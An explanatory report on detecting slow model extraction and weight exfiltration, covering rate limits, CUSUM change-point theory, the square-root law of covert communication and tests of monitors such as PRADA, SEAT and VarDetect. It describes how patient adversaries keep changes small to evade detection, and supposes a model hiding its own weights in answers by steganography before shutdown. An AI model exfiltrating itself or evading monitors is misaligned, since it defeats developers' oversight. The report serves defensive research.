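# Can rate-based anomaly detection catch patient adversaries who extract or steal AI models?

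## What rate-based detectors measure and whom they face

Companies that sell access to large AI models guard against two kinds of theft. In model extraction, a customer uses a model's answers to build a copy of it, or of some of its capabilities, without access to its parameters. In weight exfiltration, someone moves the files that hold those parameters (the weights) out of the developer's control. A rate-based detector raises an alarm when activity per unit of time departs from its expected level. It mainly counts queries to detect extraction and outgoing bytes to detect exfiltration, and it works best against thieves who act quickly. A patient adversary works slowly to stay close to normal activity, and may also spread the work over many accounts so that no single one stands out.

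Rate-based detection does not dependably catch a patient adversary if it looks at only one account at a time or only at recent activity. Developers do better with tests that add up weak evidence over long periods and across accounts. To protect model weights, a hard cap on the total data that can leave their systems also helps.

### What the thief gets and what the developer can count

Extraction from a language model usually takes the form of distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper ones, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) points out. A competitor that distils a model without permission gains capabilities at a fraction of the time and cost of developing them, and the resulting model probably lacks the original's safeguards.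 *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) also lists more ambitious goals, up to recovering the exact parameters, but the known methods need far too many queries to work on large networks. Someone who extracts a frontier model gets a student that resembles the teacher, mostly in the areas the queries covered.

The weights themselves are worth more to an attacker. The research organisation RAND (2024) describes them as the end product of the computing power, data and algorithmic work that go into training. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. To run a stolen model, a thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which they may be able to work out from the weights. The thief can then use the model without restrictions,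 and the developer can no longer monitor how it is used.

Adversaries extract a model by querying it through its normal interface, so the developer sees every query, along with the account that sent it and the time it arrived. *DistillGuard* (2026), an evaluation of defences against distillation, observes that a single distillation query looks just like a legitimate one. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and to reason transparently. The prompt seems ordinary on its own, but becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The evidence therefore lies in how many queries each account sends, how many accounts ask similar things, and how the timing of their queries is related.

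The natural way to detect exfiltration is to measure the volume of outgoing data. RAND notes that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. The weights can also be kept together on a few secured servers. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) contrast weights with the techniques behind a model, which are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and can leak through channels that carry very little data. Counting outgoing bytes therefore gives some protection to weights but almost none to techniques. Even weights are hard to protect this way, because customers expect the model to be online at all hours. The developer cannot simply disconnect the machines, and a theft would take place amid steady legitimate traffic.

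### Four devices

The idea of detecting intruders by unusual amounts of activity goes back at least to 1980. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, cites a technical report from that year by James P. Anderson, which suggested detecting people who pose as authorised users by looking for "abnormal frequency of use" and "abnormal volume of data reference". Judging activity abnormal requires a baseline of what is normal for that user. Four devices in use today differ in where they get the baseline, how much past activity they take into account, and what happens when activity crosses the threshold.

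A **fixed rate limit** allows a set number of requests or bytes per minute or per day and refuses the rest. The developer picks the number, and the limiter does not estimate normal behaviour. The count resets at the end of each period, so the limit caps how fast an adversary can steal but not how much they can take in total.

A **moving-average detector** compares a recent average with a baseline learned from earlier data. The common version is the exponentially weighted moving average, which JMP's *Statistical Details for the EWMA Control Chart Platform* (2026) defines as

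$$z_i = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)\, z_{i-1}$$

Here $x_i$ is the newest measurement (say, today's number of queries), $z_{i-1}$ is the previous value of the average, and $\lambda$ is a weight above 0 and no greater than 1. A measurement that is $j$ steps old has weight $\lambda(1-\lambda)^j$, so older measurements count less. The closer $\lambda$ is to 0, the more slowly their weight fades, and with $\lambda = 1$ only the current measurement counts. According to the documentation of the statistics package SAS, the long-run alarm limits match those of a plain average over the last $w$ measurements when $\lambda = 2/(w+1)$, so a weight of 0.25 corresponds to seven measurements.

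Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*, a set of course notes that credits the method to a 1959 paper by Roberts, gives the alarm limits. Once the detector has run for a while they settle at

$$\mu_0 \pm L\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{2-\lambda}}$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of normal activity and $L$, often 3, sets how far the average may stray. The method comes from factory quality control, where the engineer often knows $\mu_0$ in advance as a target. Nobody hands an AI company a target for how much its customers ought to ask. It has to learn the baseline from past traffic and keep relearning it as usage changes, and this opens the door to calibration poisoning, in which an adversary corrupts the very history that defines normal.

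A **test that accumulates evidence** keeps a running score, which rises with each measurement that fits a theft better than normal use, and alarms when the score passes a threshold. The classic example is CUSUM, the cumulative sum test. The Montana State notes apply a moving average with weight $\lambda = 0.25$ and a CUSUM to the same sixteen readings, with expected value 0 and standard deviation 1. No reading reaches 3, the usual alarm level for a monitor that judges each reading alone. But the last six are all above zero, and both detectors alarm on the sixteenth. The notes rate the two methods as roughly equal for quality control, and a moving average with a very small $\lambda$ behaves much like a CUSUM, so the difference between them is partly how long they retain past readings.

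The difference matters most when a rise is small and permanent. The moving average settles at the new level, and if that level is well inside the limits, only a chance fluctuation will trigger an alarm. If the developer keeps re-estimating the baseline, the rise may even become part of it. A cumulative score keeps growing for as long as the rise lasts, provided the rise exceeds the test's allowance for noise.

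A **hard total quota** counts everything from the start and cuts off access or transfer at a fixed sum. Because the count never resets, an adversary who goes slowly only delays the cutoff. A lifetime quota on one customer's queries does little, however, if the customer can come back under another name. A quota on all data that leaves a group of machines, usually called an upload limit, is much harder to get around, as long as it covers every way out.

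Only the rate limit and the quota stop anything by themselves. The other two produce alarms, which have no effect until a person or an automatic rule acts on them.

### Three adversaries

The first adversary is an outside customer who wants to extract the model. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) describes such an attacker by a query budget (how many calls to the model), a data budget (how many distinct prompts) and an interface profile (what the service accepts and returns). The paper sets no limit on what the attacker does on its own computers, including filtering the answers and training the student model. The customer chooses the prompts, their timing and the number of accounts. It sees every answer those accounts receive and finds out when the developer bans one. It does not see the developer's thresholds or other customers' traffic,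 so it has to guess what normal traffic looks like.

A ban is often only a minor setback for this adversary. Anthropic describes resellers whose networks replace each banned account with a new one, and in one case a single network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The attacker's query budget is still limited because the attacker pays for queries, and Libon and colleagues add that quotas, rate limits and monitoring also hold it down. But the main disadvantage of patience is probably that models age. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of one campaign, the operators redirected nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours, which suggests that they highly valued access to the newest model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, for language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every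 eight months. If that pace holds, an extractor who takes a year to copy a model ends up with one that a competitor could by then train honestly with roughly a third of the computing power needed at the start.

The second adversary is already inside the developer's network, either as an intruder or as someone who works there, and is usually after the model's weights. Unlike the outside customer, this adversary controls some of the network's machines or credentials, and may be able to read internal documents, learn what the monitors measure and watch how staff respond to alarms. Intruders also have an established habit of stealing data slowly. MITRE ATT&CK's *Data Transfer Size Limits* (2017), an entry in a public catalogue of intruders' methods that is still updated, lists many groups that keep their transfers small to avoid setting off volume alerts.

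A slow theft gives the adversary more time to lose access or be caught. An intruder can lose access any day if the developer changes a password or repairs a flaw, and an insider can lose it by changing jobs. Each extra week also gives every other defence another chance to detect the theft, including defences that don't depend on data volumes. The developer can also reduce the number of people who could begin a slow theft. RAND observes that most work with weights does not require free read access to the full files, so staff can use the weights through interfaces that resist copying.

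The third adversary is the model itself, acting against its developer's wishes to get its own weights or other information out. It needs neither an account nor a break-in. It receives inputs from the developer, such as prompts, files and tool results, and it controls the text it writes. That text has to leave the developer's network because it is the product. The model could hide information in an answer, a technique called steganography, and a count of outgoing bytes cannot distinguish that answer from an honest one of the same length. Going slowly is risky for the model too, because the developer may retrain it, replace it or switch it off before it has finished.

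### Why a good detector can still produce mostly false alarms

Suppose a provider has 100,000 accounts, and 50 of them are working together to extract its model. Its detector catches all 50 and wrongly flags only 1% of innocent accounts. Because 1% of 99,950 is about 1,000, the detector flags about 1,050 accounts in total, and fewer than 5% of those are guilty.

The general formula is Bayes' theorem. If $p$ is the share of accounts that are guilty, $d$ the share of guilty accounts that the detector flags and $f$ the share of innocent ones that it flags, then

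$$P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

With $p$ as low as 0.0005, the second term of the denominator is much larger than the first unless $f$ is tiny. Improving $d$ hardly helps, and in the example $d$ is already perfect. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) gives the share of 50 in 100,000 as a contrast with its own tests, where colluding accounts made up 14% to 50% of accounts in most test windows. Success in a test population with that many colluding accounts does not carry over to a real customer base.

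If the false-positive rate were ten times lower, at 0.1%, the same provider would face about 100 false alarms, and one flagged account in three would be guilty. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, cites reported false-positive rates below 0.1% for classifiers that ban distillation accounts, often less than two hours after an account starts work. But those classifiers use the content of queries. A detector that sees only query volume would probably have difficulty matching them, since many honest customers are heavy users.

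Axelsson worked through the same problem for a small computer network that logs a million records a day, about 20 of which belong to real intrusions. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, only two thirds of its alarms would be genuine at a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 records. At one in 1,000, about 2% would be genuine, and Axelsson expected that by then no one would bother to react. A security team that sees mostly false alarms learns to ignore all of them. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring alarms makes the system useless.

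A patient adversary makes this worse. The closer its activity is to normal, the lower the developer has to set the threshold to notice it, and for a given detector, a lower threshold flags more innocent accounts. To avoid this, the developer has to collect more evidence before each alarm, either by watching for longer or by judging many accounts together, though watching for longer gives the adversary more time to work.

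## What change-point theory says about small, lasting changes

### How long the window has to be

Suppose the machines that hold a model's weights send out 1,000 GB on an average day, with a standard deviation of 100 GB, and a thief then adds 50 GB every day. No single day reveals the theft, because on most ordinary days the volume already differs from the average by more than that. An average over many days is steadier. Its standard error, which measures how far it typically strays by chance, is $\sigma/\sqrt{w}$ for a window of $w$ days, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one day's volume. A lasting excess of $\delta$ a day therefore puts the average

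$$z = \frac{\delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{w}$$

standard errors above normal. In a 7-day average the thief's 50 GB comes to 1.3 standard errors, which is well within ordinary variation. Over 100 days it comes to 5, and chance alone would produce that less than once in a million tries.

A weekly detector that alarms at the usual three standard errors can still catch this thief by luck. Each week of the theft has about a 5% chance of setting it off, compared with about 0.1% for a normal week. An alarm will probably come within half a year, but it will be a single reading slightly above the limit among many ordinary ones, which a busy security team could easily dismiss.

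Because of the square root, a theft with half the daily excess takes four times as many days to reach the same number of standard errors. Long windows also respond poorly to fast thefts. A one-day burst of 500 GB is five standard deviations above normal that day, but it moves a 100-day average by only 5 GB, or half a standard error. A developer who relies on windows therefore needs several lengths at once to detect both slow and fast thefts.

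These figures are based on the assumptions that daily volumes are independent and normally distributed, and that the developer knows the true baseline, which does not drift. Even if the baseline is stable, having to estimate it from 100 earlier days adds uncertainty to the comparison, so the thief's excess falls from 5 standard errors to about 3.5.

### Adding up the evidence

Change-point detection uses statistics to detect, as soon as possible, that the distribution of a data stream has changed. Its best-known test is CUSUM, the running score described earlier, which E. S. Page published in 1954. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) sets out the CUSUM rule and the classical results about it.

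Let $q_0$ be the probability density of a measurement in normal times and $q_1$ its density during a theft. For each new measurement $X_i$, the test computes the logarithm of $q_1(X_i)/q_0(X_i)$, which is positive if the measurement fits a theft better and negative if it fits normal activity better. It adds this number to the score, and sets the score back to zero whenever it would fall below:

$$S_i = \max\left(0,\; S_{i-1} + \log\frac{q_1(X_i)}{q_0(X_i)}\right)$$

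The alarm sounds when the score reaches a threshold $h$.

In the upload example, each day adds $0.005 \times (x - 1025)$ to the score, where $x$ is the day's volume in gigabytes. Take four days with volumes of 1,080, 960, 1,120 and 1,060 GB. The first brings the score to 0.275. The second would bring it to −0.05, so it is reset to zero. The third raises it to 0.475 and the fourth to 0.65. Without the resets, months of normal activity would push the score far below zero, and during a later theft it would have to climb all the way back before it could trigger an alarm.

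On normal days the score in this example loses 0.125 on average (ignoring the resets), and on days with a theft it gains 0.125. That average gain is the KL divergence of $q_1$ from $q_0$, a measure of how far apart the two distributions are:

$$D(q_1\|q_0) = \mathbb{E}_{q_1}\left[\log\frac{q_1(X)}{q_0(X)}\right]$$

If the mean of a normal distribution shifts by $\mu$ standard deviations and its spread stays the same, the KL divergence between the new and old distributions is $\mu^2/2$. A shift one tenth as large therefore gives one hundredth as much evidence per measurement.

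A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and a longer wait when a theft does happen. Gary Lorden gave this trade-off its standard form in 1971. The developer first sets a minimum for the false-alarm interval, which is the average time between alarms when nothing is wrong, and calls it $\gamma$. Among all detectors that respect this minimum, the best is the one with the shortest detection delay in the worst case. In symbols, if the change happens at time $t$ and the alarm comes at time $T$, the best detector minimises

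$$\sup_{t \ge 1}\ \operatorname{ess\,sup}\ \mathbb{E}_t\left[(T-t+1)^+ \mid \mathcal{F}_{t-1}\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\infty[T] \ge \gamma$$

$\mathcal{F}_{t-1}$ stands for everything the detector saw before the change. The worst case covers both the starting date and the history up to it. This suits an adversarial setting, because an adversary cannot do better than the worst case by choosing when to begin.

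George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM solves Lorden's problem exactly when $h$ is set to give a false-alarm interval of $\gamma$. No other detector using the same stream, including moving averages of any length and machine-learning detectors, can have a shorter worst-case delay with as few false alarms. Developers who run a different detector can therefore still use CUSUM's delays to see the best it could do.

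The proof assumes that the measurements are independent and that the designer knows both distributions. In practice, the designer doesn't know how much a thief will take and has to guess $q_1$. The test in the upload example is tuned for an excess of 50 GB and has a built-in allowance of 25 GB a day. If the actual excess is smaller than that allowance, the score still falls on average, and an alarm will come only by chance. The developer can run several tests at once, each tuned to a different excess, but then has to raise every threshold to limit total false alarms.

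Lorden also found how the shortest possible delay behaves when the developer tolerates very few false alarms:

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\log\gamma}{D(q_1\|q_0)}$$

To keep false alarms $\gamma$ measurements apart, the threshold has to be near $\log\gamma$, and during a theft the score rises towards it by $D$ per measurement. The delay therefore grows with $\log\gamma$, so the developer can make false alarms much rarer without adding much delay. With hourly data, going from one false alarm a month to one a year lengthens the delay by less than 40%.

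### An adversary who shrinks the change

Lorden's formula holds for a change of fixed size, but a patient adversary can choose the size and shrink it if the developer makes the detector stricter about false alarms. The formula fails in this case, which Ramtin and colleagues analysed by assuming that the adversary knows $\gamma$ and letting the theft distribution approach the normal one as $\gamma$ grows.

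How the delay compares with $\gamma$ depends on the product $\gamma D$, which is roughly the evidence a theft would yield over one false-alarm interval. If the product grows without limit as $\gamma$ increases, the delay is about $\log(\gamma D)/D$, which is small compared with $\gamma$. If it approaches a positive constant, the delay becomes a fixed fraction of $\gamma$. If it shrinks to zero, the delay approaches $\gamma$. Ramtin and colleagues call the adversary covert in the last two cases, because the alarm takes about as long during a theft as when nothing is wrong.

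For a monitor that watches continuously, the quantities have exact formulas. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, start from

$$\gamma = \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(e^{h} - h - 1\right), \qquad \text{delay} = \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(e^{-h} + h - 1\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the shift in standard deviations per unit of time. The first equation gives the threshold for a chosen false-alarm interval, and the second turns the threshold into a delay. Applied to hourly data, for which they are good approximations, with one false alarm a year, they give these delays:

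| Lasting shift, in hourly standard deviations | Average delay | Delay by the classical formula | Average delay as a share of the false-alarm interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 hours | 18 hours | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 24 days | 76 days | 7% |
| 0.01 | 212 days | 21 years | 58% |

The middle row is almost the same as the upload example, because if the hours of a day are independent, an excess of half a daily standard deviation per day equals about a tenth of an hourly standard deviation per hour. The best possible test would therefore take a little over three weeks on average to detect that theft, with one false alarm a year.

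The classical formula overestimates the delay here, most of all for the smallest shift, where it gives 21 years and the true figure is 212 days. Even without a theft, though, the detector sounds every 365 days, so alarms are only 1.7 times as frequent during a theft, and the developer learns very little from an alarm. With a shift of one standard deviation, alarms are about 600 times as frequent during a theft, and each one is strong evidence of theft.

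Ramtin and colleagues also ask how much an adversary can achieve before the alarm. They define damage as the size of the shift multiplied by the average delay, which for a thief corresponds to the total excess taken. A larger shift brings in more per hour, but the delay falls roughly with the square of the shift, so the total falls. Shrinking an already very small shift also lowers the total. The thief takes less per hour and gains little extra time, because the delay cannot exceed the false-alarm interval $\gamma$. The total is largest when the shift is of the order of $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$, and this maximum grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{\gamma}$. The 2026 paper finds the same growth for measurements with normal and exponential distributions.

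Without a detector, the amount a thief takes grows in proportion to time. CUSUM guarantees the developer a limit on how much a thief can expect to take, and making false alarms four times rarer only doubles that limit.

However, the guarantee counts damage only until the first alarm. Against a covert adversary, that alarm looks like a false alarm and arrives at nearly the same rate. It ends the theft only if the developer investigates thoroughly enough to find the thief by some other means.

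### The square-root law

A similar limit applies to hidden messages. Covert communication is the study of how much a sender can transmit without an observer noticing that anything is being sent. In *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012), a sender, Alice, transmits by radio to Bob while a warden, Willie, listens. Bob and Willie both pick up random noise, and Alice hides her signal in Willie's noise.

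Willie can make two mistakes. He can raise a false alarm when Alice is silent, with probability $\alpha$, or miss a real transmission, with probability $\beta$. A warden who ignores the data and accuses Alice at random has $\alpha + \beta = 1$. For the best possible test,

$$\alpha + \beta = 1 - V(P_0, P_1)$$

where $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the distributions of everything Willie observes without and with a transmission. $V$ is the total variation distance between them, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap.

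If the two distributions are identical, $V$ is zero and the best test does no better than random accusation, no matter how much computing power it uses or how long it runs. So if the query counts of a thief's account have exactly the same distribution as those of an honest customer, no analysis of query counts can tell the two apart. The developer has to measure something else, such as the content of the queries or the links between accounts.

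Perfect imitation of normal use is easier for someone who extracts a model through queries than for someone who copies its weights out of a network. Copying weights adds bytes to the normal traffic, which changes the distribution of the volume unless the stolen data replaces legitimate data. An extractor gets useful answers even from queries that an honest customer might have sent, and can therefore behave exactly like an ordinary customer on every account. However, the extractor then learns no more from each account than an ordinary customer would.

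When imitation is imperfect, the amount that can stay hidden follows a square-root law. Over $n$ uses of the channel, Alice can send Bob a number of bits proportional to $\sqrt{n}$ while keeping $\alpha + \beta$ as close to 1 as she likes. The proof has three steps:

1. The total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence between the two distributions. A small KL divergence therefore guarantees that Willie does badly.
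2. The KL divergence adds up over independent readings, so after $n$ readings it is $n$ times the divergence of one.
3. For a weak signal of power $P$ in noise of power $\sigma^2$, the divergence of one reading is about $P^2/4\sigma^4$. Halving the power leaves only a quarter of the evidence.

Together these mean that Alice has to lower her power in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the transmission gets longer. The number of bits she can send is roughly proportional to $n$ times the power, and therefore to $\sqrt{n}$. The $\sqrt{\gamma}$ in the damage result and the $\sqrt{w}$ in the window formula also come from evidence that shrinks with the square of the deviation.

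Under the same law, if Alice tries to send much more than $\sqrt{n}$ bits, then as $n$ grows, either Willie will almost certainly detect her or Bob will be unable to read the message reliably. Bash and colleagues prove this using a Willie who only measures average power and compares it with a threshold, which is a form of rate-based detection. Even a simple average will therefore catch an adversary whose activity does not shrink over time, provided the baseline is known exactly and the record is long enough.

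Andrew Ker had earlier established a square-root law for steganography. In a file of $n$ symbols, a sender can safely change a number proportional to $\sqrt{n}$. These changes can carry about $\sqrt{n}\log n$ bits, somewhat more than in the radio version, because the receiver gets the file without added noise. In both versions, the hidden share shrinks as traffic grows, so with a hundred times more traffic a sender can hide only about ten times more data, and the share falls to a tenth. The total still has no upper limit, and an AI company sends out a great deal of traffic.

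The square-root law's limit depends on how well the warden can predict the legitimate traffic. *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) studies a hidden signal added to a public one. The warden subtracts the best available estimate of the public signal and tests the remainder. Alice can hide an amount proportional to $\sqrt{n}$ and to the variance of this remainder. A developer who halves the unexplained variance in outgoing traffic, for instance by accounting for the time of day and each customer's habits, therefore halves the amount that can be hidden in it. When the traffic is a model's own text, the developer can sometimes predict it far better by recomputing the answer.

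The square-root limit does not hold in some settings. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) proves the limit for a general class of channels, provided that the output the warden sees during silence is not a mixture of the outputs that the sender's other signals produce. If it is, the sender can blend those signals to produce the same output distribution as silence, and the warden cannot tell the two apart. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019), a review of the field, mentions that the amount of hidden data can also grow in proportion to the traffic when the message lies in the timing of packets in a queue and the sender and receiver share a large enough secret key. A monitor that counts only bytes would miss such a message.

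### Queries that no efficient test can tell apart

The results so far concern statistical differences that are too small to detect. A detector can also miss a large difference if finding it would take too much computation. Ari Karchmer proved a theorem about this computational limit for model extraction.

Karchmer (2023), in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, studies observational defences, which try to detect extraction from the distribution of a client's queries. A defence is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches adversaries and stops them from copying the model. The theorem covers models that can be computed by a moderate-size decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. If a widely used cryptographic assumption holds, no efficient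 observational defence for these models can be sound while meeting even a basic form of completeness.

The assumption concerns a problem called Learning Parity with Noise, or LPN. The task is to recover a secret string of bits from many examples. Each example consists of a random string and a single bit, which shows whether the random and secret strings have an odd number of ones in common. Noise sometimes flips this bit. Nobody knows a fast way to recover the secret string, and the assumption is that none exists. Karchmer's theorem relies on the stronger, subexponential form of the assumption, which also rules out some algorithms much slower than those usually called "fast".

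If the learner can choose the strings, however, the problem is easy. The learner can ask about one position at a time and repeat each question until the noise averages out, but such queries would stand out in any log. *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) showed that a learner can get the benefit of chosen queries without looking suspicious. Its definition requires that an observer who sees every query and answer learns nothing beyond what some random examples would have revealed. The paper constructs learners that meet this requirement for noisy parity functions and decision trees, assuming that LPN is hard. The definition is useful only for models that are hard to learn from random examples and easy to learn from chosen queries, because if random examples were enough, the observer could learn the model too.

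A complete observational defence has to serve honest clients whose queries are random draws. To anyone with limited computing power, the covert learner's queries also look like random draws. A defence that served the honest clients and stopped the covert learner would have to tell the two apart, and doing so efficiently would contradict the assumption about LPN. *Covert Quantum Learning* (2025), which extends the idea to learning from quantum data, likewise says that no defender can efficiently stop these attacks by analysing only the distribution of queries.

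The theorem applies to rate-based detectors, since a query count is one feature of the query stream. But it doesn't settle the matter for today's AI companies. Large language models are very different from small decision trees, and nobody has shown that an extractor can copy one with queries that provably resemble a customer's. The theorem also assumes that honest clients draw their queries from simple random distributions, while real customers write prompts about their work. It doesn't cover defences that use other information, such as payment details or connections between accounts, or defences that change the model's answers. A hard quota probably falls outside the theorem too, because it cuts off heavy honest users along with thieves and so gives up completeness.

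The hardness of LPN is unproved. In November 2026, *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (ChatGPT and Smart, 2026) derived a subexponential attack on some forms of Learning with Errors, a problem related to LPN. The running time depends on a theorem that the paper assumes from other preprints. The paper does not claim a practical attack, and its derivation does not cover LPN. If the LPN assumption were false, Karchmer's argument would fail, but developers would still have to find a defence that works.

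### Which assumptions real traffic breaks

Almost all of these results assume independent measurements. Real traffic has busy and quiet weeks, so a high-volume day tends to follow another. Suppose that in the upload example, each day's volume has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous day's, and the correlation halves with each additional day of separation. The standard error of the 100-day average then grows by a factor of about 1.7, and the thief's excess drops from 5 standard errors to 2.9. A longer record still helps, but the developer needs one about three times as long to get back to 5 standard errors.

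Doubt about the baseline is a more serious problem, because a longer record may not help. If usage grows and products change, the developer might be unable to predict a normal day's traffic to within 5%. A theft of 50 GB on top of 1,000 GB falls inside that margin, and averaging over more days will not reveal it, even if nobody has poisoned the detector's training data. The square-root law also fails under this kind of doubt. Ahmadi and colleagues exclude lasting uncertainty about the noise level from their proof, and they cite earlier work in which such uncertainty lets the hidden data grow in proportion to the traffic.

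Real traffic also has far more extreme days than a normal distribution predicts. One large customer who starts a new project can double the volume overnight. Such a day adds a large amount to the CUSUM score, so the developer has to raise the threshold or limit how much a single day can count, and either change makes a small theft take longer to detect. The formulas also assume a shift that begins once and then stays constant, but a thief can vary the pace or pause.

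Ramtin and colleagues assume that the adversary knows the false-alarm interval and adjusts to it exactly. An outside customer does not normally know the interval, and must either take less than they safely could or risk an early alarm. The developer is therefore in a better position against outside customers than the theory implies. An insider who can read the monitoring settings is much closer to the adversary in the theory.

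Finally, the theory describes a single stream, but an AI company watches many. One false alarm a year is manageable for a single detector on the company's total outgoing traffic. At the same rate, separate detectors on 100,000 customer accounts would together produce about 274 false alarms a day. To reduce that to one a day, the company would have to set each detector to average one false alarm about every 274 years. For a shift of one hourly standard deviation, the formulas then give an average detection delay of 26 hours instead of 15, which hardly matters. For a tenth of a standard deviation, the delay rises from 24 days to 70, and for a hundredth, from 212 days to almost nine years.

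## Tests of monitors that watch one account or one stream of queries

### From counting queries to comparing them

The simplest query-based defence is a fixed rate limit, which *A Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Distributed Computing Environments* (2025) lists among the measures against extraction. A patient extractor can stay within the limit, so researchers have built monitors that test whether the queries are distributed like normal ones. Most of these monitors ignore how quickly the queries arrive.

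*Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (2017) describes an early monitor that estimates how much of a model users could reconstruct from the answers they have received so far. (MLaaS, or "machine learning as a service", is the sale of access to models over the internet.) This estimate is close to what a developer wants to know, but honest customers receive informative answers too. *FDINet* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested a version of this monitor on image models and found that it also gave high readings for honest customers.

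*PRADA* (2018), by Mika Juuti and three colleagues, instead describes a monitor that compares each query with earlier ones. The monitor, also called PRADA, protects image classifiers, which are models that sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. For each new picture from a client, it measures the distance to the most similar earlier picture that the model put in the same class. Distances between random points in a bounded space roughly follow a normal distribution, and Juuti's team expected the distances between honest clients' pictures to do the same. Extraction attacks at the time took a few real pictures and altered them in controlled steps, so their distances bunched around a few values. Once PRADA has about 100 distances for a client, it raises an alarm if they deviate too far from a normal distribution.

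The tests used two small models, one for handwritten digits and one for German traffic signs. PRADA caught most attacks soon after they switched from real to altered pictures, within 140 queries for the digits and 550 for the signs. PRADA missed one attack on the traffic-sign model unless its threshold was very strict. At that setting, it raised many false alarms on honest clients who sent a series of photos of the same sign, as a car would while driving towards it.

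Juuti and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows the threshold and adds useless queries to make the distances look normal. They estimated that this takes 3 to 10 extra queries for every useful one. They call this a lower bound because they simulated the distances but did not produce pictures that match them. They concede that an attacker with enough accounts can get around PRADA, because it examines each client separately.

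SEAT, which Zhanyuan Zhang, Yizheng Chen and David Wagner published in 2021, counts pairs of near-identical pictures in an account's history and bans the account when there are too many. It first passes each picture through an encoder, according to 张's 2023 Chinese lecture slides on detecting model theft, *深度神经网络模型窃取检测方法*. The encoder is a network that turns pictures that look alike into similar lists of numbers. The tests on image models measured success by the number of accounts an attacker used up. Attackers who started from some real pictures lost at least 29 accounts, and SEAT wrongly flagged fewer than 0.05% of honest users. Attackers who adapted to SEAT needed 3.8 to 16 times more accounts.

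Losing 29 accounts would barely affect a reseller network like the one that ran more than 20,000 at once. But SEAT's count never goes down, so waiting helps an attacker no more than it would against a hard quota. For the same reason, as 张 points out, honest customers can also reach the threshold if they use the service for long enough or repeat queries by accident. Attackers who send ordinary pictures from public collections may stay below the threshold, because few of those pictures are near-duplicates.

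The third monitor, VarDetect, keeps each user's last 100 queries, compresses them with an encoder and measures how far their distribution is from that of the model's training images. In *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*, Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021) tested it on classifiers for clothing, house numbers and traffic signs. VarDetect raised alarms on attackers who sent random images, altered versions of real pictures or unrelated pictures from the web.

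Blocking these attackers automatically had mixed results. An attacker who sent unrelated pictures to the traffic-sign model got a copy that was 7% accurate, compared with 94% without the defence. An attacker who sent altered real pictures to the clothing model still got a copy that was 76% accurate, down from 85%, probably because this kind of attacker already has some suitable pictures. For two of the three models, the blocking threshold Pal's team chose also flagged honest users who sent pictures of the right general kind but from classes missing from the training data.

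Pal and colleagues tested two adaptive attackers. One had full access to VarDetect's encoder and altered its pictures to look normal, but VarDetect still caught it. The other mixed its queries with harmless ones. On the clothing model, VarDetect caught this attacker when 15% of the queries were for extraction, but missed it at 5%. Pal's team concluded that this mixing forces an attacker to send about 4 to 7 times as many queries.

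The older monitors PRADA and SEAT did worse in later tests by Yao and colleagues, who tried them on four image models with batches of 50 and 500 queries. With 50 queries, PRADA caught nothing and SEAT caught little. With 500, PRADA caught at least 97% of the batches of altered pictures, but at most 39% of those with natural or computer-generated pictures. *D-ADD* (2025) explains that PRADA relies on a malicious account's queries coming from clearly different distributions, which may not be true when the queries are ordinary pictures.

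Yao's own detector caught at least 80% of attack batches with only 50 queries. However, for three of the four models, the team trained it on different pictures from the same collections that some simulated attackers used. A real developer would not know which collection an attacker will choose.

### A two-sample test for language-model queries

These tests involved image classifiers. Language models receive text on almost any subject, and an extractor can use questions that look ordinary. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, June 2026) tested a monitor for such traffic. The monitor assesses each window of 1,500 queries as a whole, and the queries may come from one account, a group of accounts or the entire service.

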